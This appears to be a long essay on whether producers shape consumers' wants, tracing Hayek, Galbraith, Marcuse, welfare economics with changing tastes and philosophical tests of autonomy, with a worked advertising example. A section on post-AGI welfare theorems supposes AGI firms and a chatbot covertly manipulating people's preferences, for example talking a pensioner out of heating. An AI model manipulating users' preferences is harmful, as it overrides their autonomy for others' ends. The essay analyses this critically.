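The concession fits a little awkwardly with the argument about literature. If a want is just as important when somebody else produced it, it is hard to see why it should matter that a producer did so on purpose and with complete success. A teacher who could make every pupil love poetry would have determined what they wanted, and the poetry would be no worse for it. Hayek didn't explain this, but most plausibly he was answering two questions, with the poetry example addressing whether a want is worth satisfying and the concession addressing who is choosing.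 If a company could set consumers' wants at will, their choices would no longer constrain it. Ingham says much the same of an autocrat whose adviser can make him want any policy.

Hayek had no evidence that producers fall short of this kind of control. He inferred it from the fact that they compete, and the inference is good for particular products. A roaster that wants a customer to drink its coffee has to contend with other roasters, tea importers and the influence of the customer's family. The inference is weaker for consumption as a whole. Roasters and tea importers want people to buy different drinks, but both want people to spend more, and hardly anybody earns a living by persuading people to work shorter hours and own less. Firms can therefore push people toward higher consumption without coordinating.

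The example of other people cannot be relied on to offset the pressure either. Hayek wrote that once producers have persuaded some consumers, those consumers influence the rest. This is much like Galbraith's passive route, in which neighbours want a car because one family has one, and it may spread a producer's influence as easily as dilute it. So Hayek gave good reasons to doubt that any one company decides what people want. He left open how far companies together influence both how much people want and whether they want things they can buy or things like parks and free time.

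### Why Ford needed to know who would buy the Mustang

Until then, Galbraith had mainly asked whether satisfying wants is a good way to judge production. In *The New Industrial State* (1967), he asked who decides what the economy produces, and answered that in the most important industries, producers do.

Galbraith began with two cars. Ford was founded in June 1903 with $28,000 in cash, sold its first car that October, and employed an average of 125 people that year. The workers could fetch ordinary steel from a warehouse in the morning and shape it the same afternoon, and the machine shop that made the engines could have switched to making bicycles or steam engines just as easily. Customers complained that the brakes and cooling system did not work, and a dealer in Los Angeles reported that the front wheels turned the wrong way. Ford fixed these faults at once, and its reputation did not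 suffer.

Ford brought out the Mustang in the spring of 1964, after three and a half years of preparation. It had settled the design in late 1962, so it was largely committed to one car for about eighteen months before the launch. Engineering and styling cost $9 million and the tooling $50 million, and most of the tools could make nothing else. Ford by then employed 317,000 people. If buyers had disliked the Mustang, the company could not have corrected the mistake quickly.

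Galbraith generalizes from this contrast. He argues that advanced technology divides a task into small parts so that specialists can apply their own knowledge and equipment to each. This takes more time and capital, and ties both to one product. The longer a company waits between spending the money and selling the goods, the more it loses if conditions change in the meantime, so it tries to plan. It first tries to control its prices, because it can't estimate its income without knowing them. But a fixed price makes unexpected changes in demand worse, because the price can no longer fall to bring buyers back. The company therefore also needs some control over how much people buy.

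Galbraith used the term "accepted sequence" for the view that consumers first decide what they want, and companies then find out through the market and produce it. He called the alternative the "revised sequence". His son, the economist James K. Galbraith, describes it in The Nation's *This 50 Year-Old Economics Book Helps Explain the Corporate Republic We Live In* (2017). Large companies start with a product's design and technology, do market research, decide what they like, and then use their advertising and consumer-finance staff to make sure people buy it. *The Economics of John Kenneth Galbraith* describes the outcome as a market that companies increasingly manage in their own interest.

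Galbraith's "management of demand" included advertising, but also packaging, model changes and the design of the product itself, when a company chose these to give its sales staff selling points. He thought companies could manage demand because most goods in a rich country meet psychological needs, such as the wish to keep up with the neighbours or to feel healthy or attractive, and persuasion can influence those needs in a way it can't influence hunger. Managing demand, he wrote, moves buying decisions from the consumer, where the company can't control them, to the company, where it can.

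Galbraith limited this claim to large corporations and accepted that even they sometimes failed to persuade customers. Farmers, repair shops and most small traders still responded to the market. A later edition reported that the 200 largest manufacturers held two thirds of all manufacturing assets at the end of 1974. In the late 1950s Ford had launched a heavily promoted car called the Edsel that very few people bought, and textbook writers cited it as proof that the consumer was still sovereign. Galbraith replied that the Edsel was famous because such failures were so rare.

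### What the critics answered

The reply about the Edsel is reasonable, since one failure can't refute a claim about what usually happens, but it is hard to decide what would count as failure. When a product's sales fall, Galbraith wrote, the company tries a new sales strategy, a new design or even a new product until something works, and he treated this as successful management of demand. But a company that keeps changing its product until people buy it is behaving much as it would under the accepted sequence. He opened his chapter on the subject with a passage from *Fortune* about Bristol-Myers, which made medicines and toiletries. The company first tested consumers, then worked out a marketing opportunity, and then asked its laboratories for a product to match. This could equally be a company planning its customers' wants or one asking customers what they want before it makes anything.

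The economist Scott Gordon, whose review Galbraith quoted at the head of the same chapter, called him astoundingly naive for seeming to believe that affluence had made wants open to manipulation. Galbraith's view rests on the claim that no sober hungry man will spend his last dollar on anything but food. Hayek had already mentioned a counterexample: he remembered Europeans who went without enough to eat so that they could dress respectably. If other people's opinions can make a hungry person buy a coat, persuasion can work without prosperity, although prosperity certainly gives advertisers more money to compete for.

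The best-known critic was Robert Solow, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who later won the Nobel prize. According to the economist Joshua Gans (Digitopoly, 2017), Solow harshly criticised the assumption that advertising can easily create consumer demand. Politics had little to do with his criticism, since he described himself as politically biased in Galbraith's favour in *The truth further refined* (Solow, 1968), a later contribution to the same dispute.

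Economists usually argued instead that advertisements largely cancel out. Two detergent makers spend heavily to win each other's customers, neither gains, and the country uses about as much detergent as it would have anyway. On this view advertising is wasteful, but consumers still decide how much detergent the country makes. Galbraith dismissed this as nonsense, arguing that if advertising can move people from one detergent to another, it must also be able to move them from unadvertised products to advertised ones.

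"Must" is too strong. Persuading people to switch detergents is much easier than persuading them to do more washing, and an advertisement may do the first without the second. But the detergent makers' stalemate doesn't prove that advertising has no effect on total demand. The size of any effect is a question of fact, but the participants in this debate mostly argued about it without measurements.

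Later critics could point to what had happened to the companies Galbraith described. He had written that General Motors made about half of all American cars, so its designs were the fashion rather than a response to it. Henderson notes at Econlib that by 2005 the company's market share was less than half what it had been when Galbraith wrote. Gans compared the ten most valuable American corporations of 1967 and 2017 and found only Standard Oil, by then ExxonMobil, on both lists. He thought the big planned corporation had already reached about its greatest size in 1967, because marketing can find only so much additional demand. After that, foreign competitors, new technology and increasingly well-organised investors broke up the bureaucracies Galbraith had described.

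James K. Galbraith argued in The Nation that the Japanese carmakers who defeated Detroit were also planners, with government support, so their success does not show that competitive markets rule. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that small firms and free markets replaced the planners. It defends the revised sequence less well, because a driver who bought a Toyota in 1980 was choosing between two corporations' plans, and General Motors was supposed to have managed that choice. His father, John Kenneth Galbraith, came to accept part of this. In his introduction to the fourth edition, he wrote that foreign competition had substantially impaired the older industries' planning, and that he had underestimated how mediocre large organisations can become.

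The record therefore supports Hayek on the point he argued most carefully, that no individual producer determines what people want. It is much weaker evidence about what producers do together, since drivers who switch from one company's cars to another's still want just as many cars. Gans also gave Galbraith some credit here, observing that Google and Facebook earned nearly all their revenue from advertising, and that businesses' willingness to keep paying for it should make economists hesitate before calling advertising a zero-sum game.

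### Marcuse and the problem of true needs

Galbraith's son writes in The Nation that his father did not regard the manipulation of tastes as the gravest social ill where people are affluent and the goods unimportant. Herbert Marcuse, a German-born philosopher teaching in the United States, thought such manipulation was one of the main ways an unfree society survives. His *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) probably contains the strongest version of the claim that the system makes people's wants.

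Marcuse divided needs into true and false. False needs are those that particular social interests impose on a person to repress him, and that perpetuate toil, aggression, misery and injustice. He counted most familiar needs as false, including the needs to relax, have fun and consume as advertisements suggest. Satisfying them can make people quite happy, which he saw as part of the harm, because people content with what they have lose the ability to see what is wrong with society as a whole. He held that only vital needs have an unqualified claim to satisfaction, meaning food, clothing and housing at whatever level a society can reach.

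Hayek's example of literature does not refute this, because Marcuse did not call a need false just because it was learned. He judged a need by whose interests it served and what it helped to preserve. A love of poetry could pass that test, and so could a love of cars in a different kind of society. In the thermostat comparison, Galbraith thought the furnace partly turned its own dial, and Marcuse thought it also conditioned the person in the room to feel comfortable at whatever temperature it produced.

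This makes it very hard to say who could recognise a true need. Marcuse said that people must ultimately answer the question for themselves, but that their answers count only once they are free to give them, and that people whom society has indoctrinated down to their instincts are not free. He also denied that any tribunal could rightly decide for them. Each position is understandable, but together they leave nobody who can answer. If a car worker says he likes his car and his weekends, Marcuse can treat this as further evidence of how thoroughly society has shaped him, and it is hard to think of anything the worker could say that would count as evidence against this.

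Marcuse's standard was whether a need fits with meeting everybody's vital needs and steadily reducing toil and poverty. That is enough to rank one person's dinner above another's second car, but it doesn't settle whether the owner of a record player has a false need for music at home, or who is entitled to tell her so. Hayek had accused Galbraith of looking for a reason to force people to spend their income on purposes Galbraith approved of. The same worry applies with more force to anybody who claims to know which of other people's needs are real.

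Marcuse lived in the society he described, read its newspapers and taught in its universities. He could notice its control only if it had not produced all his needs and the standards by which he judged them. If he partly escaped that control, there is no obvious reason why only a philosopher could, and the car worker might also have some wants that he could defend after hearing Marcuse's argument.

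## Since 1971: how economists judge outcomes when tastes can be changed

Marcuse judged people's needs by a standard of his own, which most economists have been unwilling to do. They call a policy an improvement if the people it affects prefer the result. This test works only if the policy doesn't change those people's tastes.

Suppose nearly everyone in a city prefers driving, and the city is considering building a tram line. If it builds the line, most residents will prefer the tram after ten years of living with it. If it builds a ring road instead, they will still prefer driving. The tram is a waste of money judged by residents' current tastes, but a success judged by the tastes they would have after it was built. Either choice would produce residents who approve of it, so a survey ten years later couldn't show that the city had chosen well.

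The city's advisers could count only the old tastes or only the new ones. They could approve only what passes when judged by either set of tastes, though that may leave them with nothing to recommend. They could also ask which tastes people would like to have, a question that philosophers have pursued further than economists have.

### Gintis and the welfare theorems

Much of the formal case for markets depends on the two fundamental welfare theorems. According to the first, if markets are competitive, everything people care about has a price, and nobody imposes unpriced side effects on others, then trade leads to a Pareto efficient outcome, meaning nobody could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. According to the second, which needs stronger assumptions, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing money and then letting people trade. Both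 theorems take people's preferences as given.

Herbert Gintis, then a young economist at Harvard, attacked that assumption. His *A Radical Analysis of Welfare Economics and Individual Development* (1972) offered a Marx-inspired account of how society forms preferences, according to *Herbert Gintis and the Societal Origins of Preferences* (2024), a memoir by a lifelong collaborator. He then applied the problem to schooling in *Welfare Criteria with Endogenous Preferences* (1974). Schooling is a hard case for anyone who takes tastes as given, because a school that doesn't change its pupils' tastes at all has probably failed.

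According to Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, Gintis held that endogenous preferences make the welfare theorems false. The theorems still follow from their assumptions, so this claim is too strong if taken literally. But if markets, jobs and schools help form people's preferences, the theorems no longer show that a market economy serves people better than another arrangement under which they would have wanted different things.

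Albert and Hahnel also describe the reply that economists need only a simple correction, like the one they already make for education and training. A student pays fees now and earns more later, and economists count the later earnings as part of the return. They could likewise count the pleasure a listener will get from opera in ten years as part of the return on today's ticket. This seems right for someone who expects to acquire the taste and looks forward to it. It helps less when the change is a surprise or someone else arranged it, because the later pleasure counts as a return only if we have already decided to trust the later tastes.

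### Improvement without fixed tastes

In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2005) recalls that he had already proved in 1971 that economists could to some extent compare outcomes while tastes changed, without relying on either set of tastes alone. That proof covered an imaginary world with only two goods. Many theorists believed it would fail with more, so nobody followed it up. The 2005 paper extended it to any number of goods.

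The method compares what one person has at each moment with what she had just before, using her tastes at that moment. If she always likes what she has now at least as much as what she had before, and likes it more at the last step, she has followed what von Weizsäcker calls an improvement path.

Such a path cannot measure progress if it can go round in circles. A tea drinker might give up a biscuit to switch to coffee, tire of coffee after a month, and give up another biscuit to switch back. She approved of each exchange when she made it, but she ends up drinking tea again with two fewer biscuits.

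Von Weizsäcker's solution was to assume that people's tastes shift towards what they have. If someone used to tea would prefer coffee, then someone used to coffee prefers it even more, so a tea drinker who switches has no reason to switch back. He called preferences with this property adaptive, and compared them to the sour grapes of the fable, since people also come to care less about what they can't get. He proved that, under some further technical conditions, improvement paths never return to where they began, and a single function *V* ranks every combination of goods, with *V*(*y*) greater than *V*(*x*) exactly when an improvement path leads from *x* to *y*. In a 2013 draft, *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, he added that welfare economics with changing tastes is possible only if preferences are adaptive.

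This result is impressive because it ranks outcomes while allowing tastes to change. But von Weizsäcker assumed, without testing, that preferences are adaptive. Many tastes probably do settle in this way, but others don't, and some companies have good reason to keep them from settling. A clothing firm that makes last year's coat look dated every autumn is trying to produce the tea drinker's restlessness, so the ranking may fail for some of the wants that worried Galbraith most. The ranking also doesn't depend on who changed the tastes. A person whom a seller led along an improvement path counts as having made as much progress as one who found the path alone.

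Few economists took the subject further. Mattauch and Hepburn (2016), writing about climate policy 45 years after von Weizsäcker's first paper, still described him as one of a handful of exceptions.

### Explaining advertising without any change of taste

In 1977 George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed a way to avoid the problem, which Bagwell (2003), in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, sets out in a survey. They argued that what people want hardly changes, and that it isn't really the goods in shops. People want things such as prestige, which they produce for themselves from goods they buy. In the simplest version, a person's satisfaction is

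*U* = *U*(*Z*, *Y*), where *Z* = *g*(*A*)*X*.

Here *X* is the number of watches someone buys, *A* is how much the maker advertises, *Z* is the prestige the watches bring, and *Y* is everything else. More advertising raises *g*, so each watch brings more prestige. A man who ignored the watch last year and buys it this year wants prestige as much as before, but the watch now brings him more of it.

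Becker and Kevin Murphy revised the idea in 1993 by treating the advertisement as a good that people consume along with the product. Both pleasant and irritating advertisements can make the product more attractive. If viewers dislike television commercials, broadcasters compensate them with free programmes, and viewers who keep watching have accepted the bargain.

Other economists treated advertising as information. This is easier to believe of an advertisement that gives a price or an address than of one that shows only a film star holding a cup of coffee, but Phillip Nelson argued in the 1970s that even the second kind can be informative. A firm gains more from a first sale if customers will buy its coffee again, so heavy spending on advertising suggests good coffee. Richard Schmalensee pointed out that bad coffee may be so much cheaper to make that its producer gains more from each sale,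 in which case heavy spending suggests bad coffee.

These accounts explain why some advertisements contain no facts, and why jewellers compete with fashion houses, since both sell prestige. They also let economists judge advertising with their ordinary methods, because people's preferences stay the same before and after a campaign.

A drawback of these models is that nobody in them can acquire a new taste, whatever an advertiser does. Stigler and Becker wrote that advertising makes a household believe, "correctly or incorrectly", that it gets more from the product. If the belief is incorrect, counting the buyer as having gained is odd. Bagwell adds that the models' predictions often depend on assumptions about things nobody can observe, such as how much prestige a watch produces, and that people can't always avoid advertising. For example, people see a poster on a passing bus whether or not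 they like it.

Sales figures alone may not show whether an advertisement changed a taste or served an existing one. Doraszelski and Markovich (2007) modeled firms that compete by advertising and observed that the model fits either interpretation, but that judging whether the advertising did any good requires choosing between them.

### Dixit and Norman's monopolist

Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman accepted that advertising changes tastes, and judged the outcome by people's tastes both before and after the change. In *Advertising and Welfare*, a 1976 working paper published as a journal article in 1978, they concluded that firms advertise too much even by the tastes people have afterwards. This was surprising because those tastes are the most favourable to the advertiser.

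A small example shows how this can happen. A coffee roaster has no competitors, and each bag costs $2 to produce. Demand is *P* = 10 − *Q*, where *P* is the price and *Q* the number of bags. The roaster earns the most by selling four bags at $6, for a profit of 4 × (6 − 2) = $16. An advertising campaign costing $5 would make buyers willing to pay $2 more for any given quantity, which changes demand to *P* = 12 − *Q*. The best choice is then five bags at $7. Profit after paying for the campaign is 5 × (7 − 2) − 5 = $20, so the roaster advertises.

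Economists can judge the campaign by its effect on total surplus, which is what buyers think the coffee is worth minus the cost of producing and advertising it. By the old tastes, the original four bags are worth $32 and cost $8, leaving a surplus of $24. Five bags are worth $37.50 and cost $10 plus $5 of advertising, leaving $22.50, so the campaign reduces the surplus by $1.50. By the new tastes, four bags would have left a surplus of $32 and five leave $32.50, so the campaign raises it by 50 cents. Whether the campaign was a good idea therefore depends on which tastes we use. Either way, customers are worse off after paying for their coffee, by $5.50 under the old tastes and $3.50 under the new ones.

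So far this seems to contradict Dixit and Norman, since the new tastes approve of the campaign. But their claim concerns its size. Suppose that making buyers willing to pay *s* dollars more costs 1.25*s*² dollars, because the easiest people to persuade come first. The $5 campaign, with *s* = 2, is then the most profitable one the roaster could run. Compare it with a campaign half as ambitious:

| | No campaign | *s* = 1 | *s* = 2 |
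|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising cost | $0 | $1.25 | $5 |
| Bags sold | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Price | $6 | $6.50 | $7 |
| Profit | $16 | $19 | $20 |
| Total surplus, old tastes | $24 | $24.63 | $22.50 |
| Total surplus, tastes after the *s* = 2 campaign | $32 | $33.63 | $32.50 |

The smaller campaign is better by both sets of tastes, and the roaster doesn't choose it. The reason is the price rise. Going from no campaign to the full one, the roaster collects an extra dollar on each of the four bags that people were buying anyway. This money only moves from customers to the roaster, but the roaster counts it as a gain. For a small increase in advertising, Dixit and Norman showed that the change in total surplus is approximately

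change in profit − (bags already sold × rise in price).

A slight cut in advertising from its most profitable level costs the firm almost nothing and spares customers part of the price rise. The cut is an improvement whether judged by old or new tastes, because they differ only over the few extra bags.

The monopoly result holds only if advertising raises the price and economists apply the same tastes to both situations. Dixit and Norman also assumed, for simplicity, that each extra unit costs the same to make. When they added rival firms, they found an even stronger case that firms advertise too much. Bagwell explains that part of a firm's gain from advertising then comes from its rivals' profits, so there can be too much advertising even if prices fall.

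The condition about prices is easy to question. An advertisement that only tells people a product exists need not make a monopolist charge more, and Bagwell found the evidence on advertising and prices mixed. Shapiro (1980), in *Advertising and Welfare*, made the subtler objection that the analysis fails if there is more than one consumer. Valuing the four bags at $40 under the new tastes assumes that the keenest buyers already had them. But if the campaign reaches somebody who had never heard of the coffee and loves it, that person had none before, so the starting point was worse than calculated and the advertising did more good.

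Franklin Fisher and John McGowan thought economists should judge the old situation by the old tastes and the new situation by the new tastes, rather than judge both by one fixed standard. By this method, the roaster's campaign raises total surplus from $24 to $32.50. Of this $8.50 gain, $8 comes from the four bags people would have bought anyway, which they now value at $2 more each. A campaign with *s* = 3 would cost $11.25 and raise total surplus to about $34.13, so by their standard the roaster advertises too little rather than too much.

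The answer therefore depends on whether those customers really get $2 more value from each bag. If the advertisement taught them to brew the coffee properly, they do. If it gave the coffee prestige, they may, but one person's prestige often reduces a neighbour's, and the calculation omits that loss. If it persuaded them that serving any other coffee is embarrassing, they may be no better off than before the advertisement. The same demand curve fits all these cases, so economists can't tell them apart from the mathematics alone, and neither side's general verdict on advertising seems safe without knowing how the advertising affected people.

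### Where the old tastes came from

In a 1998 survey, Bowles collected evidence that the rules by which people work, trade and share affect what they care about, even when nobody intends it. This makes it harder to defend using the tastes people had before an advertising campaign as a neutral standard, even though the advertiser didn't produce those tastes.

Some of his evidence on cooperation comes from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other player, the responder, rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A purely selfish responder would accept a penny. When Alvin Roth and colleagues ran the game in the United States, Yugoslavia, Israel and Japan, proposers offered far more than that, and responders often rejected substantial offers. In a market experiment in the same countries, designed so that competition would give one side all the gains,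 players quickly accepted that outcome.

Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues then made the ultimatum game look more like a market by calling it an exchange and letting players earn the proposer's role through a trivia quiz. Proposers offered significantly less, although they had the same choices.

Bowles thought market settings brought out selfish behaviour that people were already capable of, without making them more selfish in general. In Roth's study, the high offers came from the United States and Yugoslavia, which Bowles considered the most and least market-like of the four societies. He knew of no evidence that people keep making the same choices after leaving a market setting. By his definition, then, the experiments mostly show a change in behaviour and not yet a change in preference.

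The field studies suggest more lasting effects, though with less control over other causes. The anthropologist Paul Bohannan found that the Tiv of Nigeria kept household goods and prestige goods in separate spheres and disapproved of exchanges between them. People could buy prestige goods with brass rods, but hardly anyone would use the rods to buy food. General-purpose money priced everything on a single scale and eroded these distinctions. In Rwanda, families had a duty to share inherited land, but not land they had bought, with relatives who had too little.

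Work may shape people more directly. An employment contract can't specify how hard someone will try, so an employer benefits if staff come to care about the job. A firm that employs people for life has decades to encourage this. Work can also change people without anyone planning it. Bowles cites the psychologist Leon Festinger's example of a factory worker who becomes a foreman. Giving orders conflicts with opinions he formed as a worker, and Festinger expected him to end the discomfort by adopting the opinions of other foremen fairly quickly.

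Rewards can change motives too. Researchers offered money to some of 1,261 prospective blood donors in Kansas City and Denver. Among previously committed donors, those offered money were substantially less likely to give blood. Among the less committed, money seemed to help slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant. Psychologists have found in many experiments that people who do something for a reward tend to enjoy it less. Bowles did not treat this as a case against markets, because close supervision and imposed deadlines have similar effects, and the wide choice that markets offer may strengthen people's sense of deciding for themselves.

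If this is even roughly right, earlier jobs, schools and markets partly shaped the coffee drinkers' old tastes. Economists can still use the old-taste standard to see what one campaign changed, but not what people would have wanted without any influence, because nobody has ever lived without it.

### The welfare theorems with AI in them

Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, restated the first welfare theorem for an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. A companion paper with the same main title, published two months later in 2026, covered the second theorem. Both papers drop the assumption that the economy doesn't affect people's tastes, because an AI system that understands how a person forms preferences could change them.

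The restated first theorem guarantees an efficient outcome if seven conditions hold. The one that matters most here is that nobody can unilaterally manipulate another person's autonomy, beliefs or formation of preferences unless prices compensate for it or institutions govern it. The others are, in rough terms:

- Society has settled before trading begins whose welfare counts, including whether any AI system's does.
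- Every right that affects people's welfare has a price, an assigned holder or legal protection.
- An AI agent that buys for someone chooses as that person would want, or the price covers the cost of the difference.
- Buyers can check where goods came from, how good they are and who is liable for them.
- Everyone takes prices as given and chooses the best they can afford.
- People always want a little more of something that has a price, and small changes in what they have don't cause sudden jumps in their welfare.

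Perrier gives the example of an AGI company that sells a service cheaply while using technology to influence its customers' attention and preferences. The market for the service clears and the service looks like a bargain, but customers may be made worse off by this influence, which has no price. The theorem then no longer guarantees efficiency, though the outcome could still be efficient. The suggested remedy is the usual one for pollution, a tax or rule that makes the company bear the cost it imposes.

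Pollution, however, is easier to tax than a change in tastes. Someone with asthma dislikes smoke both before and after the factory opens. If a company has changed its customers' tastes and they now like the result, a tax official has to decide whether to measure the damage by their old tastes or their new ones. In Perrier's model, autonomy is part of each person's welfare, and satisfying an induced preference is worth less than satisfying one the person formed themselves. This is reasonable, but it is an assumption, and the official would still need to know how much less the induced preference should count.

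The paper on the second theorem calls the problem a manipulation externality. It treats a person's preferences as the output of a process whose input is the person's history of information, training and surroundings. A manipulation externality occurs when someone else's action alters that process. This undermines the theorem if it changes which affordable alternatives the person would prefer to the planned outcome, and if nobody has anticipated, priced, compensated or regulated the change. Neither a person's own learning nor the effect of public information counts as a manipulation externality.

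A government might give a pensioner $100 so that, at current prices, she will choose to heat her flat. Before she spends it, a chatbot persuades her that she would rather have lottery tickets. Her budget and the prices are the same, but the plan fails because it relied on preferences she no longer has. The restated theorem therefore requires that nobody can impose such an unpriced manipulation between the transfers and the exchange.

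This is one of seven conditions that Perrier shows the standard proof needs, though a different proof might not need all of them. Suitable supporting prices must also exist, and the group whose welfare counts must stay the same throughout. Institutions must protect rights that no amount of goods could replace. If an AI system's preferences vary with context, there must be a stable rule for deciding which of them count. AI systems must not disrupt the plan by rewriting or copying themselves, unless prices or rules already account for this. And the authorities must be able to tell whether they achieved the outcome they aimed for.

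Both conditions about manipulation also apply without AI. A coffee poster that changes someone's tastes without compensation breaks the first theorem's condition, so actual markets probably never met it. Perrier accepts that economists already recognize manipulation as a market failure, but argues that AGI changes how common and far-reaching it is once companies can treat shaping preferences as an engineering problem.

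The definition also has a loophole, because it classes a change in preferences as benign if the person can then afford nothing she would like better than what the plan gave her. A chatbot therefore interferes with the theorem if it turns the pensioner against heating, but not if it makes her perfectly content with whatever the government had decided to give her, regardless of how it does so. This is sensible if the aim is only to check that a plan will hold, but it also classes as benign the case that troubled Marcuse, in which people are satisfied because someone has arranged for them to be.

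Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, would object to both chatbots. Ruan would stop treating satisfied preferences as the final measure and ask instead whether people gain a lasting ability to flourish, which includes having real options, being able to refuse or leave, and being able to revise their aims. The contented pensioner could fail that test. Ruan leaves decisions about what flourishing includes, and how much each part matters, to public procedures in which the people affected take part. If a chatbot has already talked to those people, it may have changed the opinions they bring, just as it can change their tastes.

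## Since 1971: when a want shaped by others still counts as one's own

Every want has causes outside the person who has it. If that alone disqualified a want, no want would count as a person's own, and the objection would apply no more to advertisers or AI than to any other influence. The objector needs some way to tell which influences stop a want from being the person's own.

Philosophers discuss this as a question about autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as living by reasons and motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulation. According to the entry, any plausible account of basic autonomy must count most adults as having it, since we hold most adults responsible for what they do and think it wrong to run their lives for them. A test of autonomy that nobody passes is therefore probably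 wrong.

A dentist who doesn't care about cars might see advertisements for ten years in which calm, successful people drive a certain make of luxury car along empty coastal roads. By the end, she might want one badly enough to spend $90,000 on it.

### Endorsement

In 1971 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared drug addicts who crave the same drug and take it. One hates the craving and wishes he could resist it, so he can sensibly say that he takes the drug against his will. Another is happy to be an addict and would try to revive the craving if it faded. They differ in their second-order preferences, or preferences about which preferences to have. On Frankfurt's view, a desire is fully a person's own if she wants it to be the one she acts on. Wanting to feel the desire is not enough, since a doctor who treats addicts might like to feel the craving for an afternoon, to understand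 her patients, without wanting to act on it. Gerald Dworkin, another American philosopher, defended a similar test.

The dentist's want passes if she is glad to be someone who loves fine cars and content to act on it, and fails if she finds the craving embarrassing and wishes she could get rid of it. The advertisements make no difference, because the test depends only on how her wants fit together now.

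The test depends on what it means to identify with a desire, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem with two possible meanings. If it means only admitting that the desire is part of you, an addict can identify with a craving he hates. If it means approving of the desire, many traits that are plainly a person's own fail the test, such as the vanity of a man who wishes he weren't vain.

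### History

John Christman proposed in 1991 that we judge whether a want is a person's own by looking at how it developed. Aylsworth's *Autonomy and Manipulation* (2020) sets out Christman's three conditions. First, the person did not resist the want's development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Second, her lack of resistance is not explained by anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

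Suppose the dentist reads the advertising agency's research notes and learns that the campaign targeted professionals who worry that others don't respect them, and tied the car to that worry. She might laugh and order the car anyway, or she might feel used and lose her pride in wanting it. So the history test can give opposite results for two people who saw the same advertisements and want the same car.

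Aylsworth thinks this is an advantage, because some people accept being manipulated. In one of his examples, Samantha has tried everything to stop smoking and asks a hypnotist to make her stop by whatever means work. In another, Ricardo tells a news site that he wants to read a wider range of opinions, but keeps going back to a few partisan outlets. The site then shows him advertisements that subtly suggest wide reading will make him more attractive, and he starts to read more widely without knowing why. Maya's news sites use her unconscious fears to sell her things she doesn't need. She would reject this manipulation if she knew about it, while Ricardo might accept his. Aylsworth still expects most manipulative advertising to fail the test, since few people would accept a company's profit as a good reason to tamper with their desires.

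A weakness of the test is that its verdict may depend on who explains how the want was formed. The agency could truthfully say that its films taught the dentist to notice good design, and she might accept that account but reject the one about her insecurity, which is also true. Requiring her to be minimally rational doesn't settle which account she should hear.

### Adaptive preference

Jon Elster, a Norwegian political theorist, named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He was interested in people who stop wanting what they can't have without noticing why they stopped. Elster thought this was a serious problem for anyone who judges a society by how well it satisfies people's wants, since a society can also satisfy people by giving them few options and letting their wants adjust.

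Von Weizsäcker used "adaptive" more broadly than Elster, for any taste that shifts towards what a person has. Elster excluded changes that people make on purpose, as when a runner with a ruined knee deliberately takes up chess and learns to love it.

To apply this test to the dentist, we need to know what she used to want and what options she had, as well as which advertisements she saw. Suppose she once wanted to work three days a week and paint, but every practice in the city insisted on full-time staff, and over some years the wish faded and an interest in cars replaced it. Her want for the car would then be adaptive, even if she is proud of it. But if she could easily have worked three days and still preferred five days and the car, a lack of options doesn't explain the want.

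The tests can therefore disagree about the same car:

| The dentist's situation | Endorsement | History | Adaptive preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is glad to love cars, accepts how the advertisements worked, and had good alternatives | Her own | Her own | Her own |
| She is glad to love cars, but would have resisted if she had known the advertisements used her fear of failure | Her own | Not her own | Her own |
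| She is glad to love cars and accepts how it happened, but stopped wanting free time only because she couldn't get it | Her own | Her own | Not her own |
| She willingly cultivated the taste at 30 and wishes at 45 that she could lose it | Not her own | Her own | Her own |

Some philosophers go further than Elster and hold that people whose options are severely limited are not autonomous even if they freely chose to live that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this view would deny autonomy to someone who freely joins a strict religious order, and that it risks reserving the word for ways of life the philosopher approves of.

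### Arrington and Crisp on advertising

In *Advertising and Behavior Control*, Arrington (1982) applied Frankfurt's test to advertising and found that most of the desires it produces pass. He agreed with Hayek that a learned want can be a person's own. He wrote that he had not always liked Burgundy or the music of Erik Satie, but that the desires were truly his once he had them. He disowned his desire for a steak sauce whose commercial he hated, but fully accepted most of the desires that advertising had given him. His best evidence was that he often bought the same product again without regret.

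Arrington also argued that if he bought a Mazda RX-7 knowing that his family would then have dangerously little to eat, television would have compelled him. Television would not have compelled him if he resisted the urge or could afford the car. He thought that advertisers seldom control people, because controlling an action means intending to bring about every condition for it that isn't already met. A brainwasher tries to do this, but a car advertiser relies on a wish for power or adventure that buyers already have and gives them a particular object for it.

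The philosopher David Braybrooke had complained that consumers might want different things if profit-seeking companies offered them a wider choice. Arrington called this claim empty because everyone would want different things in a different world, just as nobody in a tropical paradise would want shelter. He is right that the mere possibility proves nothing. But a company may have a financial motive to narrow the alternatives to its product, and no such motive lies behind the cold weather that makes us want houses. Elster's test also depends on whether people actually gave up a want because they couldn't satisfy it, which is a more definite question than what they would want in another world.

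Roger Crisp, a British philosopher, replied five years later in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire*, which contrasted two purchases. A man reads about a clothes sale and buys a jacket because he likes its colour and can afford it. In a New Jersey cinema, the audience buys ice cream because the screen has flashed messages too briefly for anyone to notice. Crisp held that only the man makes a decision. He put much ordinary advertising in the same category as the cinema messages, including constant repetition and any advertisement that links a product to unconscious desires for power, status or sex.

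Crisp's main argument against Arrington uses Frankfurt's test. Many of us have a strong second-order desire not to be manipulated without our knowledge and for no good reason. We accept an actor's manipulation because it is part of the entertainment, but we are supposed to choose between products on their merits. So a desire that comes purely from persuasive advertising conflicts with the buyer's desire not to be manipulated, even if the buyer is happy with the product. For Crisp, buying the product again doesn't show that the desire is the buyer's own, because very successful manipulation would also lead to repeat purchases.

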